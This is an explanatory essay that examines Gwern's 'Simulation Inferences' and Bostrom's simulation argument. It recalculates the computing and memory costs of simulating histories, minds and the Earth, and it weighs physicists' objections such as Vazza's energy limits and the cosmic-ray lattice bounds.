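# Gwern's "Simulation Inferences": what a simulator's computing budget implies about our world

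## What the essay asks and the figures it starts from

*Simulation Inferences* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long research essays on a personal website. It considers the idea that our world might be a computer simulation, and its subtitle is "How small must be the computer simulating the universe?" The essay asks how much computing such a simulation would take, whether anyone could ever have that much, and whether we could work out anything about the machine from inside. On the last question, Gwern concludes that we could learn almost nothing, because a simulator can take shortcuts in the computation.

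The essay's benchmark for a fast computer is IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer as it stood in 2009, so the core of the text probably dates from about then. Gwern must have revised it later, since it links to a 2020 paper by the astronomer David Kipping on the odds that we live in a simulation.

### Bostrom's three options

Gwern starts from the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true. Either almost no civilizations at our level survive to gain the enormous computing power that physics seems to allow, or almost none of those that gain it run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. Bostrom's ancestor-simulations reproduce the whole mental history of humankind in enough detail for the people in them to be conscious.

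The argument does not establish which of the three is true. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulation, and Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

Gwern condenses this to three options: civilizations with tremendous computing power don't exist, they exist but don't use it to simulate people like us, or they exist and do. Gwern notes that these cover every logical possibility. But in this short form, the third option means only that some simulations of people like us exist. It doesn't follow that we are probably in one unless two more things are true.

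One is a matter of numbers. Write f_P for the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach technological maturity, f_I for the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N for the average number that each interested civilization runs. Bostrom then gets the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

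If one civilization in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested, and each interested one runs a million histories, the product is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. If each runs only one history, f_sim drops to about one in ten thousand. Even if every civilization survived and ran exactly one ancestor-simulation, the odds of being in a simulation would be even. The third option therefore needs many simulations, which makes Gwern's point weaker than it looks when he calls it implausible that future civilizations would not bother to simulate the past "even once or twice".

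The other requirement is a step from the fraction to our own case. If a fraction x of people like us live in simulations, and nothing we know bears on which group we belong to, then our confidence that we are in one should be x. Bostrom calls this a bland indifference principle and defends it by comparison with a genetic test. If x% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects, then x% is the sensible estimate of your own chance of carrying it until you are tested, however different you are in other ways. Gwern's question matters here because the principle applies only when we have no evidence about which group we are in. If people inside a simulation could detect traces of the machine, then our finding such traces, or failing to, would be evidence of that kind.

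The argument also depends on an assumption from the philosophy of mind, that a computer reproducing the workings of a brain in enough detail (at the level of individual synapses, say) would have experiences. Bostrom and Gwern both take this as given.

Bostrom thinks the second option would require a remarkable convergence. Practically every advanced civilization would have to ban ancestor-simulations and enforce the ban, or practically all of their members would have to lose interest in running them. Gwern is more dismissive, arguing that humans put so much effort into entertainment, and so much of that into video games, that they are unlikely to give up simulation. Historians would also very much like to rerun the past. That leaves the first option, which raises the question of whether the computing power can exist at all.

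### What one simulated history costs

Bostrom's estimate counts brains and very little else. The senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second, which is trivial next to the work of the cortex, and Bostrom assumes that a simulator can fill in most of the physical surroundings only when somebody looks. (Some physicists reject that assumption, and their much higher cost estimates follow from rejecting it.) The total is then a simple product:

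people × years per person × seconds per year × operations per second per brain

For the last factor, Bostrom uses a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Researchers had already reproduced one function of the retina, contrast enhancement, on a computer, and scaling up from that patch of tissue to the whole brain gives the low end. Multiplying the number of synapses by how often they fire gives the high end. Gwern cites estimates that start lower, at 10^13.

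In his footnote, Bostrom assumes that 100 billion people have ever lived, for 50 years each, and that a year has 30 million seconds. He calculates that simulating this history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Gwern uses the same range, but the multiplication is wrong. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which gives a total of 1.6 × 10^20 seconds of brain activity, so simulating one history would take about 1.6 × 10^34 to 1.6 × 10^37 operations. The printed range matches a year of 3 million seconds, the figure in a 2001 draft of the paper, so Bostrom seems to have corrected the length of the year without updating the total.

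The factor-of-sixteen error makes little difference here. Bostrom compares the computation needed to simulate a history with the capacity of a planet-sized computer built on known design principles, which would perform 10^42 operations per second. He says a history would take less than a millionth of that computer's power for one second. With the product corrected, the history that needs the most computation would take about sixteen millionths.

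### The ultimate laptop

Gwern wants a firmer upper limit than a design sketch provides, and takes one from the physicist Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if only the laws of physics limited it.

The speed limit comes from energy. To carry out a logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics requires this to take at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is the system's average energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the work among parallel components does not raise this limit, because they share the same energy and each one runs correspondingly slower. A kilogram can supply at most the energy equivalent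 of its entire mass, E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The memory limit comes from entropy, which is in effect a count of the states a physical system can be in. A system with W possible states can hold log₂ W bits. Lloyd estimated the number of states by treating the litre as a box of radiation carrying all that energy, which gave a limit of about 2 × 10^31 bits.

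Nobody is going to build Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which has turned all its matter into energy. Lloyd says its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than one error in every ten billion operations, and even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also worked out a less extreme version in which ordinary atoms store one bit each and compute through the electrical forces between electrons and nuclei. A kilogram of that matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

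Gwern allows for error in Bostrom's figures by adding five orders of magnitude, so that a history takes 10^38 to 10^41 operations, and concludes that the ultimate laptop could still run "millions or billions" of civilizations every second. This is too low, since the division gives 5 billion to 5 trillion. Gwern doesn't need the exploding laptop, because Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would run even a 10^41-operation history in ten seconds.

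### From Roadrunner to a simulated history

Lloyd's limit describes what physics permits, but the first option is about what civilizations will achieve. Gwern therefore supposes that humanity never gets near the limit but does build processors with the total volume of the Earth, about 1.08 × 10^24 litres. Each litre would have to perform 5 × 10^26 operations per second for the whole to match one ultimate laptop.

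Roadrunner ran at 1.4 petaflops, or 1.4 × 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, so one such litre equals about 360 billion Roadrunners. Reaching that level from a single Roadrunner takes a little over 38 doublings. Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles at a steady pace, usually given as every 18 months. At that pace the doublings take 57 to 59 years, depending on whether their number is rounded down or up. Counting from 2009, that gives a date in the second half of the 2060s. Gwern remarks that such simulations could begin within the author's lifetime.

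The comparison sets one litre of the imagined machine against the whole of Roadrunner. After the doublings, humanity would therefore have a supercomputer as fast as one litre, but still 10^24 times slower than the planet-sized machine.

| Cost of one history, in operations | Histories per second on the ultimate laptop | Time for one history on one litre |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 to 10^36 (Bostrom's printed range) | 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^14 | 23 days to 63 years |
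| 1.6 × 10^34 to 1.6 × 10^37 (the product redone) | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^13 | 1 year to 1,000 years |
| 10^38 to 10^41 (Gwern's padded range) | 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^9 | 6,300 years to 6.3 million years |

The conclusion holds on the printed figures, since one machine could finish simulating the entire mental history of humankind in somewhere between a month and a lifetime. On the padded figures, one machine could only "begin" the task. But a million of these one-litre machines would fit in a cube ten metres on a side, and they would cut even the padded range to between two days and about six years. The padding would therefore delay Gwern's timeline by a few decades at most, provided computing power keeps doubling.

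Supercomputers have nearly kept to the 18-month doubling schedule. The fastest machine on the latest TOP500 list, from November 2026, is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10^18 arithmetic operations per second (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Gwern's number for Roadrunner is close to that machine's theoretical peak (its measured speed was nearer 1.1 petaflops), so the fairer comparison is with LineShine's own peak of 2.736 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). That is almost 2,000 Roadrunners, or 10.9 doublings in 17 years, compared with 11.3 on the 18-month schedule.

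The projection has held up well on average, but growth has slowed recently. Frontier, the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop, scored 1.1 exaflops in 2022, and the record has doubled only once in the four years since. At that rate, the remaining 27 or so doublings would take until the 2130s.

Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and Gwern also flags it as a dubious assumption. But the argument doesn't depend on when the computing power arrives. If chips stop getting faster, Gwern argues, a civilization could accumulate cheap, durable, low-power processors over millennia. Anyone who claims that the computing power will never exist has to explain what keeps every civilization below the threshold forever, and even a permanent slowdown doesn't explain that.

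### Extinction

Gwern observes that extinction is the easiest way to ensure that humanity never has the computing power. Perhaps advanced civilizations reliably destroy themselves, and the essay suggests rogue AIs, nuclear war and nanoplagues (runaway self-copying machines too small to see) as possible causes. Stagnation could be just as deadly, since a species that never leaves its solar system remains exposed to a disaster that engulfs the whole system. Universal self-destruction would also explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in so large a universe.

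Bostrom treats this as the most natural reading of the first option, but he also allows that civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. If almost no civilizations at our level reach a posthuman stage, we have no good reason to expect that we will, so Bostrom says we may hope the third option is true. Gwern has the same thought in a parenthesis, asking whether one wouldn't rather exist in a simulation than not exist.

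Bostrom notes that discovering a hazard that practically no advanced civilization escapes would make the first option more likely and the other two less likely. If human civilization came close to technological maturity with no clear peril in sight, that would have the opposite effect. Gwern puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks humanity will never be able to simulate worlds, or will lose interest in doing so. That seems too quick, since Bostrom's 2003 paper recommended spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three options, and we can't infer how often civilizations survive from computing speeds.

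In the earlier example, one surviving civilization in a hundred is interested in running simulated histories, and each interested one runs a million. For the chance that we live in a simulation to fall below one half, more than 9,999 civilizations in every 10,000 must perish before they can build the computers. A danger that killed 99% of civilizations would still leave simulated people far in the majority. A million histories is also a low figure, since a planet-sized computer could run that many in under twenty seconds, even if each took the most computation estimated. The less computation a history takes, the closer to universal extinction has to be.

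## Gwern's view: our world reveals almost nothing about the simulator's computer

*Simulation Inferences* considers the objection that, even if the computers can exist, it makes no difference whether we live in a simulation. On this view, if the simulation is accurate enough, the people inside could observe nothing that would settle the question, which makes it meaningless to them, "more theology than philosophy". Gwern half agrees, accepting that we should be wary of theories that can't be refuted in most circumstances. Simulators could reveal themselves by visibly breaking the laws of physics, but Gwern expects this to be rare, because tampering would spoil a simulation run for research or entertainment.

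Bostrom is more confident in his 2025 FAQ, where he calls the simulation hypothesis testable in the sense that observations could make it more or less probable. For example, a window could pop up in front of you, saying that you live in a simulation and inviting you to click for more information, or the simulators could lift you out into their world. Evidence about the other two options also bears on the hypothesis indirectly. He doubts that any simple experiment could show which of the three options is true, but the same goes for most theoretical science.

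The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Because you asked* that the hypothesis "remains unfalsifiable". Most of what Bostrom says is compatible with this. The simulators could easily confirm the hypothesis by showing us a pop-up window, but the hypothesis is close to impossible to refute. Even a lifetime without such a window is very little evidence against it, because Bostrom also thinks simulators could prevent anomalies or edit the brain of anyone who noticed one.

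Gwern's main reply is that even if we can't find out whether we live in a simulation, we can work out what would follow if we did. The host computer would have to be powerful enough to produce our world, so our world sets a lower limit on its computing power and on the size of the host universe.

### The n + 1 bound

Gwern argues that if our universe takes n units of space-time to simulate, the host universe must have at least n + 1, because the host contains the simulation and nothing can be larger than itself. Gwern means larger in information, so the host could have fewer particles than our universe appears to have.

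Gwern also assumes that the host universe has physics similar to ours and, above all, that it is computable, meaning that a computer program could in principle work out what happens in it. Gwern argues that this is the simpler assumption, because if the two universes were too different, it would be hard to explain why anyone would create ours or where they would get a detailed description of it.

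People already simulate worlds whose physics is nothing like ours, often for fun. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The host could be as strange to us as we would be to an inhabitant of that grid. Its physics might not even be computable. Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, imagines that our own physics turns out to be uncomputable, as Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed, and asks why a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own couldn't simulate ours.

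The inequality doesn't depend on most of this, since storing n units of information takes room for n units under any physics. Gwern needs the resemblance to convert those units into litres and kilograms, using the limits Lloyd derived from our laws of physics.

### A universe that simulates itself

A proof by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute seems to contradict the bound. Wolpert proved that a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer itself. The proof appears in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024), and *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2025) is the journal version.

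The universe has to evolve deterministically, in discrete steps, by rules a computer could work out. Everything outside the computer must have a finite number of possible states. The computer must be able to run any program on data it reads from its surroundings, and its owners must be able to extend its memory without limit.

The function g(t, w, n) gives the state of the whole universe at time t if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. To calculate the state of the universe it runs in, a program needs its own text as the input n. This doesn't cause an infinite regress. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program does exactly what the procedure would do with that program's own text. So for any chosen t, there is a program n* that takes in w, calculates g(t, w, n*) and stops.

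Wolpert gives an example that he considers a mild form of cheating. The computer records the initial state of its surroundings, then only counts until time t. After that, it calculates the state of its surroundings at time t and adds its own state at that moment, which is easy to work out because it had only been counting. The computer thus produces a complete description of the universe at time t, but finishes it some time after t.

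Wolpert proves that this delay is unavoidable if the surroundings have more than one possible state. A computer that finished exactly at time t would have to store descriptions of both its surroundings and its own memory, which together are longer than the memory. So Gwern is right that a universe can't contain a full record of its current state. But it can contain a full record of a past state if the computer has enough memory, so the host doesn't have to be another, larger universe.

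Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets the conditions, and he notes that cosmology may prevent it from doing so. Anyone estimating the size of a real computer can ignore self-simulation. But the counting computer, whose state took so little space to record, still shows that a description can be far shorter than the thing it describes. This is why the n + 1 bound is so weak.

### From every particle to one mind

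Gwern begins with the most demanding case, in which the host simulates every particle in the observable universe. Gwern assumes 10^86 particles and a megabyte to describe each one, and estimates that storing them would take about 10^55 ultimate laptops. That would be correct for one bit per particle, but a megabyte is eight million bits, so the total should be 8 × 10^92 bits. At Lloyd's 2.13 × 10^31 bits per machine, storing that would take about 4 × 10^61 laptops, several million times Gwern's figure.

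The first way to save computation is to simulate only humanity's light cone, the region of space and time that can exchange signals with us. This saves less than it might seem to, because the observable universe is by definition the part whose light has had time to reach us. The simulator can leave out whatever distant places have done since they emitted the light we now see. For example, it can skip the last billion years of a galaxy whose light took a billion years to reach us.

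Cutting the simulation down to the solar system removes the stars and galaxies themselves. The computer then only has to supply what arrives from them, such as starlight and cosmic rays. Cutting it down to the Earth removes the Sun and planets too, leaving sunlight, tides, meteorites and the data that space probes send home. (The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that even the Earth alone would cost too much.)

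Gwern then shrinks the simulation to the area immediately around one person, leaving out the rest of the Earth, including other people whenever they are elsewhere. Bostrom describes a similar arrangement, in which the simulator runs a few important people in full detail. It either generates everyone else only when they meet one of these people, or fakes them from stored statistical patterns without giving them any experiences.

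Unlike the earlier steps, this one removes minds as well as scenery. The result is no longer an ancestor-simulation, and simulated people without experiences don't count towards the simulated majority in Bostrom's formula. A simulator with one conscious inhabitant per world would need to run billions of worlds to match the number of conscious people in a single full history.

After that, only a brain remains, receiving nerve signals in place of a body and surroundings. The last step replaces the brain with what Gwern calls the mind "as a suitable abstraction". This leaves out the molecules and perhaps the individual neurons, and keeps only the processes that thought and experience depend on. Nobody knows whether anything so simplified would still be conscious, because nobody knows how much of the brain's workings experience requires.

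### How a simulator saves work

Lazy evaluation means computing a detail only when something needs it. A simulator could leave the contents of a closed drawer uncomputed until somebody opens it, and the craters of a distant moon until somebody points a telescope at them. Bostrom notes that video games already work like this, drawing only what a player can see and generating new terrain as the player reaches it. Unlike a game designer, a simulator could also read the observers' brains, since they are part of the program, and anticipate where someone was about to look. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulator could edit the memory of it or go back to a saved point and run the scene again.

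Caching means storing a result to avoid computing it twice. Gwern's main example is Hashlife, a method of running the Game of Life that Bill Gosper (1984) described in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, and every other cell will be off.

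The obvious program applies this rule to every cell at every step. Hashlife works with square blocks and stores each block's future after computing it. A block alone determines the future of only its middle, because outside influences spread in from the edges at one cell per step. For example, a 4-by-4 block determines its central 2-by-2 square one step ahead.

In a 4-by-4 block with only the central four cells on, each of those four has three neighbours on, so all four will be on at the next step. Hashlife stores that result. If the same block turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program looks up the result instead of applying the rule.

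Each larger block consists of four smaller ones, so the savings compound. An empty grid 2^32 cells wide has about 1.8 × 10^19 cells, but all four quarters of an empty block are the same smaller empty block, so Hashlife needs only 33 blocks to represent the grid, one for each size from a single cell upwards. Changing one cell adds at most 33 new blocks. For the largest block, Hashlife stores a future about a billion steps ahead.

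Gosper tried the method on a pattern that travels across the grid and leaves a trail of debris. Once the initial chaos had settled into repetition, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes. In the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Tomas Rokicki described a simpler program with the same kind of caching. It took constant time per step on a pattern whose population kept growing.

Gosper combined caching with lazy evaluation. The user chooses a window in space and time, and the program computes only what could affect that window. Different parts of the grid can be at different times during the computation, so the computer need not calculate events in the order they happen in the simulated world. Gosper ended by asking readers to imagine that whatever runs our own reality saves computation in similar ways.

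Hashlife loses no information, but it relies on repetition, so it runs badly on chaotic patterns. The molecules in a cup of tea practically never repeat an arrangement, so exact caching would save little computation for a simulator who wanted every molecule right. To save much more in a world like ours, the simulator would have to accept an approximation.

Console emulators, programs that imitate old games machines, give an idea of how much an approximation can save. Gwern collects these figures, in which the processor speed is a rough guide to the computing power required:

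| Machine | Rough imitation | Accurate imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Entertainment System | 25 MHz, with modified games | 1,600 MHz |
| Super Nintendo | 300 MHz | 3,000 MHz |
| *Pong* (1972), transistor by transistor | no figure | about 15,000 MHz |

The *Pong* figure is an extrapolation, since a 3,000 MHz processor reached at most ten frames a second and a television needs fifty. The level of detail matters more here than the complexity of the original machine. *Pong*, a bat-and-ball game, is by far the simplest of the three machines, yet imitating its transistors takes fifty times the processor speed that a passable imitation of a Super Nintendo does.

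Errors can reveal that a simulation is approximate. The Super Nintendo game *Speedy Gonzales*, for example, freezes at a switch near the end unless the emulator reproduces a rare quirk of the hardware, so a player could use that switch to detect an inexact emulator. But Bostrom's simulators would watch for such moments and repair them, which emulators don't do.

The n in Gwern's bound must therefore be the amount of information the simulators need to produce our observations by the best method available to them, not the number of particles our universe seems to contain. We can't infer that amount from the apparent size of the universe, because a real galaxy and a well-computed image of one would look the same through a telescope.

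### How small the computer could be

To estimate how small the simulator's computer could be, Gwern asks what fraction of an ultimate laptop could run a mind that needs 10^17 operations per second. Gwern concludes that the computer need only be "moderately bigger" than a cube one Planck length wide. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, and physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need at that scale.

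Dividing 10^17 by Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second actually gives about 2 × 10^-34 of a litre, a cube roughly half a picometre wide. That is far smaller than an atom, but its volume is about 4 × 10^67 times that of the Planck-length cube.

Even the corrected cube isn't physically meaningful, because Lloyd's figures don't scale down that far. The cube's share of the laptop's energy is about 1.7 × 10^-17 joules. A photon with that energy has a wavelength of about 12 nanometres, roughly 20,000 times the width of the cube that is supposed to contain it.

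We also can't infer a minimum speed for the computer from our experience, because we wouldn't notice if it took a century to compute one second of our lives. But it must have enough memory to store the mind, however slowly it runs.

Gwern cites several estimates of how much a brain stores. Christopher Cherniak counted 10^10 neurons in the cortex with a thousand usable synapses each, and assumed one bit per synapse, which gives 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. Thomas Landauer used memory tests to estimate that people retain about two bits per second, or a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime. At the other extreme, Ralph Merkle estimated that describing each atom would take at most 100 bits, though he thought describing whole molecules instead could take 50 bits or less per molecule.

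Gwern doesn't convert these estimates into sizes, but Lloyd's memory limit makes the conversion easy. The table assumes 50 years of learning for Landauer's estimate, 10^26 atoms in a brain, and a world population of eight billion.

| What the computer stores | Bits | Width of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| What one person remembers (Landauer) | 3 × 10^9 | 5 nanometres |
| The synapses of one cortex (Cherniak) | 10^13 | 80 nanometres |
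| The same for everyone alive | 8 × 10^22 | 0.16 millimetres |
| Every atom in one brain (Merkle's upper limit) | 10^28 | 8 millimetres |

On Cherniak's estimate, the memory for one mind takes up over a thousand trillion times the volume that its processing speed requires. These sizes are also rough, but less so than the half-picometre cube, because the radiation in Lloyd's laptop has a typical wavelength of about 25 picometres and an 80-nanometre cube is thousands of those wavelengths across. Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter, at one bit per atom, would need a speck about ten micrometres wide, roughly the size of a human cell, to store the same 10^13 bits.

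Gwern's lower bound was therefore much too low, but the conclusion still holds. A host needs about 10^13 bits to store one mind, or 8 × 10^92 bits to store every particle at a megabyte each. These requirements differ by a factor of nearly 10^80, yet the person inside could have the same experiences in either case.

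## The physicists' objection that the cost is too high, and the replies

Gwern assumes in his lowest estimates that a simulator can leave out most of the physical world. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that it can't leave out nearly enough. He calculates the energy and time that a computer obeying our laws of physics would need to simulate the universe, or only the Earth, and concludes that no such computer could do either.

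### Surface area and heat

Work on black holes led physicists to the holographic principle, which limits how much information a region of space can hold. The limit grows with the region's surface area rather than its volume. The maximum is roughly one bit per Planck area (the square of the Planck length, or 2.6 × 10^-66 square centimetres). Packing in more would make the region collapse into a black hole.

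For ordinary matter, which is nowhere near collapse, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a tighter limit, and Vazza's figures come from it:

maximum bits = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here E is the energy in the region, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and R is the region's radius. A limit based only on the Earth's surface area would allow about 10^84 bits, but Bekenstein's formula gives 9.8 × 10^74.

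Vazza also uses the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Erasure leaves a memory with fewer possible states, which lowers its entropy, so the computer must give off enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, this is 2.6 × 10^-16 ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). Vazza counts this energy once for every bit when the simulation starts, and again at every time step.

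That second requirement is open to question, because a computer can in principle use reversible operations, which never destroy information. Vazza acknowledges this, but says that some logical operations and all error correction require erasure. However, a computer can make the logical operations reversible by keeping their inputs. Only error correction then has to erase information, and a machine that rarely makes mistakes would rarely need to do it.

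### Three simulations

| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to erase them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 ergs |
| The Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.55 × 10^59 ergs |
| A coarse Earth | 1.2 × 10^-21 cm | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 ergs |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10^78 ergs, and simulating another like it would take 3 × 10^30 times that much energy. Even if erasing information took no energy, Gwern's n + 1 bound would still rule out such a simulation.

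Simulating the fully detailed Earth depends much more on how much energy it takes to erase bits. A black hole with a third of the Sun's mass could store all the bits, but erasing them once would take the energy equivalent of more than 140,000 Suns' mass, about half the mass of the star cluster Palomar 2.

Vazza's coarse simulation of the Earth leaves out anything too small for our experiments to detect. A particle's wavelength shrinks as its energy rises, so the most energetic particles we detect probe the finest detail. The most energetic so far are cosmic rays, at about 3 × 10^20 electronvolts, but they only probe the atmosphere. Neutrinos pass through the whole planet, and in 2025 the KM3NeT collaboration reported one with an energy of around 10^17 electronvolts and a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres.

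Vazza therefore replaces the Planck area with a patch of that width and reduces the number of bits in proportion. This is lenient to the simulator, because Bekenstein's formula has no patch size to enlarge, and an ordinary three-dimensional grid with that spacing would need about 6 × 10^89 cells to fill the Earth.

Setting up the coarse Earth takes only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which Vazza thinks an advanced civilization might manage. The difficulty is running it. A neutrino crosses 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres in 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, so the simulation has to advance in steps that short. One simulated second takes 2.4 × 10^31 steps, and each step updates every bit at least once:

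1.65 × 10^51 bits × 2.4 × 10^31 steps ≈ 4 × 10^82 operations

Vazza follows Lloyd in assuming that the computer is a black hole, the densest computer physics allows. The smallest one that could store the coarse Earth would have a radius of 1.3 nanometres and a mass of about 9 × 10^17 kilograms. Its speed depends on its temperature. At ten million degrees, his estimate for matter falling into a black hole, it could perform 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit. At the hole's own temperature of 140,000 degrees, it could perform 8 × 10^15.

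One simulated second would then take between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds of computing. Vazza converts this to 14 million to 100 million years, but the lower figure should be 1.3 million. Even with the corrected figure, one simulated day would take 115 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. The people inside wouldn't notice the delay, but nobody outside would live to see the result.

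Vazza calculates that the computer would need at least 10^73 ergs per second to run the coarse Earth in real time, equivalent to the mass of about six billion billion Suns every second. That figure includes the energy needed to erase information. The run times are the stronger part of the case because they follow from Lloyd's speed limit and don't include erasure.

### Longer steps and other constants

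Vazza then supposes that the simulator can somehow move neutrinos accurately in much longer steps, of 10^-20 seconds, which he takes as the shortest interval anyone has directly measured. He estimates that a simulated second would then take between 40 and 10,000 seconds, but his own speeds give about 180 to 12,500 seconds.

He puts the power at 10^44 to 10^47 ergs per second, and the upper end matches the output of the brightest quasars. This looks too low, since counting the energy needed for erasure in every operation the black hole performs gives 10^56 to 10^60. Still, changing the step cuts the computing time by a factor of more than 10^11. The laws of physics don't fix the length of the step, which depends on how the simulator chooses to compute a neutrino's path.

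The host universe might also have different constants of nature. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes by randomly varying six constants, including the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the mass of the proton, across 40 orders of magnitude each. He kept the universes where a computer could run the coarse Earth in real time on the power of one nuclear reactor, with both conditions scaled to the universe in question. Many combinations passed, but they differed from our constants by orders of magnitude, and Vazza doesn't guess which of them would permit life. If the host's laws are different altogether, he considers the question beyond science.

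### What a simulator has to reproduce

Bostrom replies in his FAQ that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume a comprehensive simulation. His argument requires only a world that looks real to the people in it.

Edge and Brown (2026) make the same reply in a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which also published Vazza's paper. In an essay about the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that his three conclusions are probably correct for a world computed from the particles up. But they think a simulator only has to keep people's experiences coherent, for example by supplying a photon when somebody makes an electron drop to a lower energy level.

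They also cite Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's estimate that people take in only about ten bits per second out of everything that reaches their senses. The brain does a great deal of work to extract those ten bits, so the figure doesn't measure how much computation it takes to run a mind.

Vazza anticipated this reply. He argues that if many people share a consistent world, the simulator needs a consistent model of it, which "quickly escalates" into a detailed simulation of Earth once anyone does physics experiments. He allows one exception, in which all scientists are unconscious extras who report fake measurements. Edge and Brown object that he asserts the escalation without showing it.

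Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth takes 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second. Eight billion brains, at Bostrom's estimate per brain, take 10^24 to 10^27. For Vazza to be right about shared worlds, experiments would have to increase the computation needed for the minds by a factor of at least 10^55.

A neutrino observatory records flashes of light in ice or water, and a simulator has to supply those flashes. Physicists already simulate such events on ordinary computers when they interpret their data, by following one particle and its products along their path, without a grid of 10^-21 centimetre cells through the rest of the planet.

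In 2003 Bostrom listed the more awkward cases, in which people build devices that exploit microscopic processes and then check the results independently. Computers are one example, since a simulator can't easily fake the answer to a long calculation. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, put the Bitcoin network's computing at around 10^23 operations per second, and doubt that a simulator could easily approximate it. That would add roughly an eighth to the lowest estimate of the computing needed for all the brains. The computing needed for chemistry and biology is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how crude a simulated cell could be before a biologist noticed. But the simulator would only need detail where somebody was looking or where it affected something people could check.

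Vazza concedes that his method doesn't apply to a simulation of a single mind. He says such a simulation poses no obvious computational difficulty and is particularly hard to test with physics, which assumes a reality outside the observer. Vazza (2026) answered the commentary on the social network Mastodon, where he stood by his case and joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other that they had missed the point.

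His calculation is good evidence against a host with our physics that computes the whole Earth at neutrino scale, but it gives little reason to doubt Bostrom's ancestor-simulations, which don't require that much detail.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Some physicists have looked for signs of a simulation instead of calculating how much computation it would need. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, started from the way physicists already simulate small pieces of the world. To study the force that holds protons and neutrons together, physicists replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a regular grid of points. At the time, the simulated regions were a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres, roughly the size of a proton). The computation needed rises with the fifth power of the region's width and the inverse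 sixth power of the spacing, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as much computation.

Beane and his co-authors supposed that our universe runs on a cubic lattice and that its simulators used the version of the method that takes the least computing. A lattice barely affects a particle whose wavelength is much longer than the spacing. When the wavelength is close to the spacing, the particle's energy depends on its direction relative to the lattice. The spacing also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for a finer lattice.

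Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles available for such a test. Their numbers fall off steeply above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. (The paper prints 6 × 10^20, but its conclusion is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.) The usual explanation is that protons above that energy collide with the microwave background as they cross space and lose energy. A lattice with a spacing of about 10^-12 femtometres would also produce a similar cut-off, and a much coarser one would remove cosmic rays that we do observe. So if there is a lattice of this kind, its spacing is at most about 10^-12 femtometres. Beane and colleagues also derived much weaker limits from the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and from measurements of the strength of electromagnetism.

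If the lattice itself caused the cut-off, the highest-energy rays would arrive unevenly from different directions, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. That pattern would be striking evidence of a lattice, but its absence would prove much less, because the collisions would stop the rays before a finer lattice had a visible effect. The Planck length is 60 million times smaller than the bound, which leaves a wide range of lattice spacings that cosmic rays can't reveal.

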